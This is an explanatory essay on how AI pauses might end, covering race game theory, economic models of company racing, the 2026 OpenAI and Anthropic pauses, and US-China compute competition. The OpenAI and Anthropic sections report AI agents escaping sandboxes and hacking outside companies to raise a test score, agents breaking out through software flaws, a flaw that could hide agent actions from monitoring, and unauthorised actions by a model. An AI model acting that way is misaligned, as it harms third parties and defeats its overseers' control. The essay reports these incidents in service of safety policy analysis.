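# What happens when an AI pause ends: restarted races and the geopolitics that could make them worse

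## What would an AI pause stop, and how could it end?

An AI pause is a halt to work that makes the most capable artificial intelligence systems more capable. A company that pauses may continue to sell access to its existing systems and to do safety research, which tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Proposals range from a six-month break by a handful of companies to a treaty between the United States and China that would last for years. People who propose a pause mostly fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it, and they want time for that ability to catch up.

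Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, and reports that most of them took any pause to be temporary. When a pause ends, the race may resume in worse conditions than before. The rivals might be closer together, with far more computing power and a broken agreement between them.

### Compute, the lead and the takeoff period

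Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of rules for slowing AI down, divides a company's compute among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and finding better methods) and safety research. All three run on the same chips, so a company that stops one can move the chips to another. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to an estimate Gan cites. A pause on research does not by itself stop anyone from making more chips.

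The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, together with the work to surpass them. A leader's lead is the number of months since its best system matched the follower's current best. If the follower's best system in October matches the one the leader had in April, the lead is six months. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. It can be longer than the lead, because followers progress partly by copying, and they have less left to copy as they get closer to the leader.

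AI systems can also do AI research, which is why many forecasters expect progress to speed up. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios, has as one of its milestones the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. The takeoff period runs from there to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The project puts it at about 18 months if nobody slows down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about international agreements, writes the speed of progress in that period as

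speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here F is the capability of the best AI, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. K is total compute, and x is the share of it that goes into capability research. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by an AI of capability F, and Gan assumes it grows tenfold between start and end. With ε set at one half, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. F then takes about 15 of the 18 months to reach one half, and about three more to reach 1. A follower three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. These numbers describe an assumed scenario, as Gan says, and nobody has measured them.

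In this notation a pause sets x to zero. F stands still while K goes on growing.

### Who stops, and what stops

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops alone. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026 after their models hacked outside sites, and they largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A country can pause alone by passing a law that binds only its own companies. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis of caps on training, warns that very strict American rules might drive the leading companies abroad, or make both the companies and the rules irrelevant. In a mutual pause, rivals stop together under an agreement.

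Rivals who pause together must still agree on where each of them stops. *AI breakout time* (2026), a proposal for an enforceable pause, mentions two ways to freeze development at the present frontier. A pause could hold every company at its own current level, or it could let the laggards catch up to the leader and go no further. If the race later restarts, the leader keeps its advantage under the first rule, while everyone may start level under the second.

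Proposals also differ in the activity that they would halt.

| What stops | What may continue | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | Smaller runs, work on better methods, products | The size of every large run |
| All research on AI models | Serving customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Capability research only | Safety research, serving customers | That "safety" compute really does safety research |
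| Release of new models | Training and testing inside the company | What reaches customers |
| Use of the newest AI in AI research | Research with the help of older AI | Which model the researchers use |

The first row is the classic proposal, and how hard it is to enforce depends on the threshold. Monitoring every run above 10²⁶ calculations is much easier than monitoring every run above 10²⁰, as AI Impacts notes, and a fixed threshold gets harder to enforce as the world's compute grows. A halt to releases stops the least, because companies learn how to build stronger models mainly by training them. They would keep learning in private while the public and regulators saw nothing new.

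The pause in the last row targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's 2026 call for a global pause rested on the same concern. In Fudan University's account, the company treated the point at which AI systems develop their own successors as the critical threshold. A government could also slow the feedback without stopping it. Gan lists options from the AI Futures Project that include allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for their research. Another option would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models stronger. A third would cap the risk of catastrophe that each company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. Strictly, these are slowdowns rather than pauses, but they raise many of the same questions about rivals.

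### Why rivals find it hard to stop

In this example, two countries, North and South, can each pause or race. The table shows each country's score for every outcome, with North's first. Higher scores are better.

| | South pauses | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South pauses, North gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If South races, North gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for North whatever South does, and the same holds for South. So in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

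Now suppose both governments come to believe that even the winner of a race may lose control of its AI, so the score for racing while the other country pauses drops from 4 to 2. Each country now prefers to pause if the other does. But pausing alone still scores 0, so each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to pause. If North thinks that South will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to North and racing is worth 1 + p. North should pause only if p is above one half.

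This can lead to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. North builds a large data centre for safety research. The same chips could train a stronger model, and South cannot tell which they are being used for. South's estimate of p falls below one half, so it resumes training. North takes this as proof that it was right to build the data centre, and the two states end up in a race that neither wanted.

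In the first table, a stable pause requires a larger penalty for cheating or a smaller benefit from winning. In the second, inspections that show each side what the other is doing may be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model of two rival states to show that the smaller the winner's advantage, the less the states need to fear losing control of AI for a mutual pause to be stable. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) also makes a pause rational in more cases. But mutual racing always remains an equilibrium in the model too, meaning that neither state gains by being the only one to stop.

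People disagree about whether the first table or the second describes the United States and China. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposals, one commenter argued that each government could always gain power by building AI somewhat stronger than the agreed limit, and that greater fear of AI would only make them agree on a lower limit and then break that one. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

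### How a pause ends

AI Impacts lists several ways a cap on training could disappear. An agreement between rivals can also fail through open withdrawal or a secret breakout. These endings differ a good deal in how much time they leave to prepare.

- A set date arrives and nobody renews the pause. This gives the most warning, and it gives it to everyone. Regulators can write the rules that will follow, while companies can line up chips for the runs they mean to start on the first morning.
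- Someone declares a condition met, such as a safety standard or a working inspectorate. The warning is good if outsiders can watch the condition getting closer. A commentary from NUS, the National University of Singapore, faults Anthropic's appeal on this point, since the company did not say what safety research must achieve before work resumes or who would verify it.
- The government repeals the pause. After a change of government there are usually months of notice, from the campaign to the vote on the new law. A rival's breakthrough may leave only weeks. AI Impacts calls this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.
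- A court strikes the pause down. Everyone can see the lawsuit coming, but not the result, and a ruling can take effect at once.
- A party openly withdraws from an agreement. The others then have whatever notice period the treaty lays down, provided that the departing party respects it.
- One party resumes in secret while the others still observe the pause. This is a breakout, a term from nuclear diplomacy; as *AI breakout time* recalls, the old nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. The others get no notice at all. They have only the response window, the time in which they can detect the breakout and act before they lose their position. Gan argues that this window shrinks as a pause goes on, because growing compute lets a covert programme reach the frozen frontier sooner.

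A pause with a planned ending can still end early. For example, a government that has scheduled a restart for 2040 could lose an election in 2036, and its successor could lift the pause then.

The effects of a pause also depend on how abruptly it ends. AI Impacts argues that a pause leads to a later burst of progress only if the limit is lifted suddenly and companies can then quickly make up the progress they missed. It recommends planning the exit from the start, for instance by keeping safety audits of training runs in force or raising the ceiling in steps. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, doubted that politics would allow such an orderly exit. She argued that countries outside the pause would determine when it ended, because as they caught up, pressure at home to lift the restrictions quickly would grow and a gradual exit would become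 hard to defend.

In the same debate, Matthew Barnett raised the possibility that a pause meant to be short could never end. He pointed to the ban on nuclear tests above ground and to bans on genetic engineering, which began as temporary measures and stayed in place. He thought that an indefinite AI pause would either collapse disastrously or need increasingly harsh international pressure to maintain. If it collapsed, AI development would also restart suddenly, but later and with more compute available.

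### From the 2023 letter to Plan A

The idea of an AI pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including many scientists and business leaders, but the companies did not pause.

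Even among the signatories, few really supported a six-month pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the debate later that year could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, and when the pause ended the world would be in the same position as before, but with faster chips.

The participants also described other versions. A "surgical" pause would come just before AI turns dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced systems to study, and would be slightly shorter than the leader's lead. Planning it would require knowing how far away dangerous AI is and how large the lead is, and nobody knows either. A "regulatory" pause would last until a working agency could examine new models. A total stop would have no planned end, though according to the blog it is hard to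 imagine one that worked for more than a few years.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed version of the idea so far. It is a scenario written as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and its main path is called Plan A. Its central demand, quoted in Axios' *First look*, is a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without that agreement.

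Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped to write the scenario, describes the scenario's steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side may audit. From the early 2030s they raise a common ceiling on AI capability, both at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of the best human experts and use a vast number of AI systems of that level, under heavy guard, to work on making stronger AI safe.

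Gan dates the agreement to 2029, the pause to 2035 and the restart to 2040. Semafor instead describes a pause of "a couple of years", and Astral Codex Ten describes roughly ten years of work at the expert level. Part of the confusion may come from a shorter shutdown at the start of the agreement, which a participant in the online discussion mentions. The restart date is also less fixed than it looks. Astral Codex Ten explains that superintelligence follows so soon after 2040 for the sake of the story, and that if trustworthy AI systems asked for time until 2100, people should give it to them. Plan A ends when a condition is met, and its dates come from a guess about how long that will take and from the fear that the agreement will not last much longer.

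The scenario also includes alternatives, which thezvi (2026) summarizes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Under Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time, under Plan C the leader uses its lead for safety work, and Plan D is the current race. Plan S is a full stop to frontier development. The project's writers have sympathy for Plan S but do not recommend it, because they expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them nevertheless called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". They left the Plan S storyline unfinished, so it does not show whether the stop holds.

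## When one AI company pauses, do its rivals keep going?

Plan A and Plan S are still proposals, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did stop parts of their own work. Each acted alone and set its own terms for restarting. Their rivals' behavior during these pauses is the closest thing to a test of whether a unilateral pause spreads, but it is a weak test because the pauses lasted days or weeks and did not stop other capability research.

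### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and in September

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a locked test environment reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

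In August OpenAI described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments and monitor more of what happened in them. It was also still holding back its largest planned training run.

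Altman then argued for making such checks routine. In a 14 September post reported in Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), he wrote that the companies' older safety policies dealt with the release of finished models and neglected what happens during training. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before each round of reinforcement learning that it expects to raise capabilities a lot. He added that slowing down did not mean stopping.

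Six days later OpenAI stopped again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It covered both the training and the internal use of the company's frontier models. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services to move between systems and get online. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to monitor agents and shut them down.

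OpenAI set the condition for ending its September pause and judged for itself whether it had met it. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A rival that wanted to know whether OpenAI had stopped, or how safely it had restarted, had to rely largely on OpenAI's word.

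### Anthropic's summer pause and its winter delay

Anthropic also paused in the summer, when it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic disclosed the pause only around the beginning of September, so for most of that time competitors may not have known there was anything to respond to.

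The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is different because no incident prompted it. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and needed time to meet them. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

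In a note cited in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei concedes that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay and make up for part of the lost time, though far from all of it. He also announced a different kind of pause. For the first 14 days after training each model, Anthropic will not use it for research into stronger capabilities, though it may use it for safety work. He wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more powerful than its predecessors.

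Anthropic will extend the delay beyond the January date if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Here too, the company itself will decide whether it has done enough.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. But he does not see the delay as a first step towards a full stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would therefore like him to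 say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he would not, competition is only part of the reason Anthropic keeps going.

### What the rivals did

None of these pauses clearly set off another. OpenAI stopped in the summer and in September because its own agents had escaped, and Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents with its own models. The two summer pauses came close together, but each company had a sufficient reason of its own. Anthropic's winter delay had no such trigger, so it was the clearest test of whether a rival would join in. OpenAI replied within hours. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability, but announces no matching delay.

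The evidence on Meta is thinner. In a headline about OpenAI's August pause, PYMNTS described Meta as flooring the gas. That fits the prisoner's dilemma, but Meta would look the same if it had already been working at full speed before the pause. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has said that people must not agree to hand society over to AI, but that remark doesn't commit Meta to anything.

Some precautions did spread. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI promised the same within days. Amodei calls this mechanism a "Race to the Top". Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He thinks the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is also in the lead. But letting in evaluators is a far smaller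 sacrifice than stopping a training run, and according to thezvi, the companies still give evaluators less than full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Many employees of AI companies do not expect rivals to follow if one company pauses alone. More than 1,200 of them signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, which says that no company can ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reports. According to Fudan University's summary, a June report from Anthropic had warned that a company that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

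Competition law may make it harder for companies to stop together. Amodei says they cannot coordinate their pace without an antitrust exemption from the government. OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a joint pause would break the law, according to a Wired report cited by Infobae. Altman answered that each company could start on its own without waiting for an exemption, and that government help was needed mainly to coordinate with other countries.

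By November OpenAI was less comfortable with acting alone. It writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. That uncertainty corresponds to the unknown p in the example of North and South, the probability that the other side will also pause. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so that companies can compare their progress. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

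OpenAI gives no figure for the competitive disadvantage. Showing that a pause had driven customers to a rival such as Google would require months of spending data from many platforms, compared with spending before the pause. A single day's spending on one platform is not enough, because prices and new releases also affect it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The rise is equally poor evidence of the competitive effect, though it suggests that investors were not alarmed.

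There is better evidence that brief pauses barely slow a company's overall progress. In November METR estimated, from internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, WSOC-TV reports. Anthropic reached that pace in a year when it had also stopped some training for several weeks.

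On 29 September, while OpenAI's frontier training was still suspended, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

### Why a company keeps racing

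The same paper models why companies keep going. Three companies pass through the takeoff period, and each devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. The companies choose only the capability share. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI becomes dangerous. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps something of value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much.

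The chance of winning depends on who finishes the takeoff period first, but only to a degree. For a company that finishes at date T,

chance of winning = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all companies)

The number κ measures how much finishing early raises a company's chance of winning. If κ is 0, finishing early makes no difference, and if κ is very large, the first to finish almost always wins. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month. At that value, a company that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

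Now suppose a company is considering one more month of delay. Gan calls the resulting fall in cumulative hazard the value of a month. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period, and a total of 0.12 means roughly an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. Suppose a month's delay by all three companies would lower the total by 0.06, or 6 percent in Gan's units. A company that delays alone lowers it by only a third as much, 2 percent. That company also loses 0.25 percent of the value of its gains because they arrive a month later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls. The combined loss of 2.75 percent is larger than the 2 percent benefit, so the company keeps going. If all three delay together, their chances of winning don't change, so each loses only 0.25 percent and gets the full 6 percent benefit.

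In general, a racing company accepts the extra month only if

value of a month ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, which Gan sets at one half. The right-hand side is the company's hurdle. For three companies, it is about 8.3 percent a month, including 7.5 percentage points from the contest for the prize. If a common rule bound every company to the same research share, the hurdle would be just r, about one thirty-third as high.

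| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

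Companies race harder when there are more of them, assuming the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of companies. Each newcomer is another rival to win the prize from, and each company accounts for a smaller part of the total danger. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

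In the model, the case closest to the events of 2026 has only one of the three companies holding back. If that company cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the level of the common rule, the other two keep going but reduce their share from 50 to 35 percent, which delays them by only about two months by Gan's formula for finishing dates. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

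When one company holds back only a little, its rivals may either slow down or speed up. Their chances of winning have improved, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but they also gain more from each further month of lead. They slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what every survivor keeps, because the first effect is then stronger, and speed up if it is smaller. With three companies, the two effects balance when the prize is exactly three times what every survivor keeps, which is the value Gan uses.

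### Why sharing everything would slow the race

In the model, the race would, surprisingly, slow to the pace of the common rule if every company immediately published all its capability findings. They would all be working from one shared frontier, so nobody could get ahead and research would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize. One company's research would also bring everyone's more dangerous models closer. It would move the shared finishing date and the shared danger in the same proportion, so each company would weigh the whole danger against the whole gain in time. The race would slow less if the prize didn't depend on speed but the companies kept separate frontiers, as the table shows.

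This depends on companies publishing all their findings immediately. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that holds back its best methods still has a reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Anthropic is becoming more secretive during its delay. It has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and Mathur reports that it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

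The model also gives a reason for caution about pauses that companies spend on better safeguards. If every company devoted 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, the racing companies would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because going fast would be less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, to 54 percent, but the extra capability research would offset part of the improvement.

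Gan's exact figures deserve little weight. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 50 percent research share is an assumption. Gan chooses κ so that racing companies arrive at that share, so the dominant role of the contest in the 8.3 percent hurdle is largely a result of that assumption. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. The comparison between acting alone and acting together is more robust, because each company bears the full commercial cost of its own delay but removes only part of the danger.

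A more basic limitation for studying restarts is that each company in the model chooses its research share once and keeps it, so none can stop, watch what the others do and start again.

### From six weeks to a year

Gan's formula for the prize gives a rough idea of how much a pause lowers a company's chance of winning. If one of three evenly matched companies finishes six weeks late, its chance falls from 33 to 31 percent, and if it finishes a year late, to 17 percent. These figures are illustrative, because they rest on an assumed value of κ, and a six-week pause may delay the finish by less than six weeks, since compute keeps growing during the pause. But they fit what happened in 2026, when companies accepted short delays and Amodei refused a long one. He still calls six weeks "substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

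A longer pause also changes the calculation for rivals. A competitor can do little with an 11-day gap, which it may not hear about until later. If the leader paused for a year, a competitor that knew about it could hire the leader's researchers, sign long contracts with the leader's customers and train a new model. Rivals had no such opportunity in 2026, so the calm that year is poor evidence of whether they would take one.

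The companies also chose pauses they could easily reverse. OpenAI kept its staff and chips, and could resume reinforcement learning as soon as it judged its repairs sufficient. The 2026 record shows that a leading company can halt such work, find real flaws during the pause and resume within two weeks. A company that had stopped for a year might first have to rebuild its research teams. Anthropic's delay is somewhere in between, since the company has moved more than a hundred people to other work. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, OpenAI and Google will have enough time and notice to take advantage of it.

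## If the United States paused, who would continue and how fast would they catch up?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, their American rivals kept working. A law could make all American companies pause at once, and the remaining competitors would then be foreign, mostly Chinese.

### What the two governments and Chinese researchers say

In his September essay, Amodei asked for slower progress, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials responded mainly to the last two requests. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking unfair competition, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relays the Washington Post. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries cite national security to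 keep advanced technology from others. He also called for strong safety rules and global governance of AI, Exame (2026) reports. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) cites Chinese experts who think that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the aim of containing China.

These complaints about American motives don't show what China would do if the United States stopped. Chinese researchers were blunter. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that a pause is feasible for people who already have resources but not for people still building their careers. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why Americans always get to set the game and change its rules. Both were objecting to a pause that would bind them. A unilateral American pause would not bind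 them, so their remarks mainly show how little they would want to join a pause.

Fundraising and spending plans are better evidence of intent. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) announced that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan, about $5 billion. Exame reports that 60 percent of the money will go to the next generation of Z.ai's GLM models and to a system that can train itself.

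The American government does not want to stop. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its competitive edge over China.

Amodei proposes to deal with China by lengthening the American lead. He wrote that if Washington tightened chip controls and acted against distillation and model theft, China would slow enough for the lead to grow significantly over the next three to five years. Anthropic has published a similar scenario, in which democracies reach a "commanding lead" by 2028. Amodei treats the lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt safe, and none had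 a clear answer.

### Who has the means to continue

China's AI industry depends heavily on foreign chips. By the end of 2027 about two-thirds of its compute will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centres abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much training data over the internet could have taken months.

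Third countries matter here mainly because they host computing power that Chinese companies rent. Most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House says the Beijing company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand. Pressure on host countries can work. After Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

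An American pause could undo some of this if it covered training but not chip sales. American customers now take most of the chips that don't go to China. If they needed fewer for training, Nvidia would have more reason to look for buyers and tenants elsewhere.

China's chips are improving but remain far behind Nvidia's. Huawei's next accelerator will do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the bandwidth of Huawei's newest links between chips at less than half of Nvidia's. Chinese companies also have less money for AI. In April, Kyle Chan told a U.S. House committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while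 four large American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that electricity cannot make up for missing chips and memory. China also has not been drawing its researchers home in large numbers. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian expects any loss of talent during a slowdown to be too small to matter. That is plausible for a few months but less certain over several years, because a pause would take away the chance to work at the frontier, which is one reason these researchers stay in America.

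An American pause would not remove the copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, that people already have. But having a copy of a model is not enough to develop a more advanced one, and even running it can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American pause would also bind American developers of such models, so developers in other countries would depend on what Chinese companies chose to release.

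Chinese models might become less available abroad than they are now. The Trivium China podcast describes a speech in which Xi Jinping reaffirmed support for open-source AI, but it also discusses the possibility that Beijing will restrict the export of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing will panic, as Washington did, once a Chinese model can match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Beijing could well block the export of such a model and still allow its developer to train the next one.

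### How far ahead is the United States?

The most widely used estimate of how far China trails the United States comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one capability score. The lag for each Chinese model is the time since an American model first reached the same score. By this measure, China has been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never less than four. In Epoch's table, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, scores 145.

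Epoch measures the lead using public release dates. American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the real lead is probably longer. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that published an analysis of an American slowdown in December 2026, adds two months to account for this difference.

Published test questions also make Chinese models look better than they are. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese companies train their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to.

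Stanford's 2026 report on the state of AI seems to contradict all this, but it compares test scores, which don't measure how many months behind China is. It put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA*, which argues that a slowdown could help China. If the best American score rises by half a percent a month, that gap amounts to a lead of more than five months. On another set of tests in June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than Zhipu's GLM 5.2, yet a Western model as good as GLM 5.2 had come out only four months earlier. The Stanford figure also describes a single month, while Epoch's is an average over several years.

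The size of the US lead also changes. The UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November the gap was probably widening again. Tom's Hardware reports that it may grow to nine months, because Washington had restricted the rental of chips abroad and American companies had made distillation harder.

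All of these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts them with the forward-looking gap, the time China would need to catch up. That gap matters more for a pause, and estimating it requires knowing how much of China's progress comes from American work.

### How much does distillation contribute?

To distil a model, a developer has to ask it a huge number of questions. The technique has ordinary uses. The Allen Institute for AI used it to build its open model Olmo 3, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Distillation can be very effective. A small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

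Chinese companies also do this with American models, against the wishes of the American companies. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

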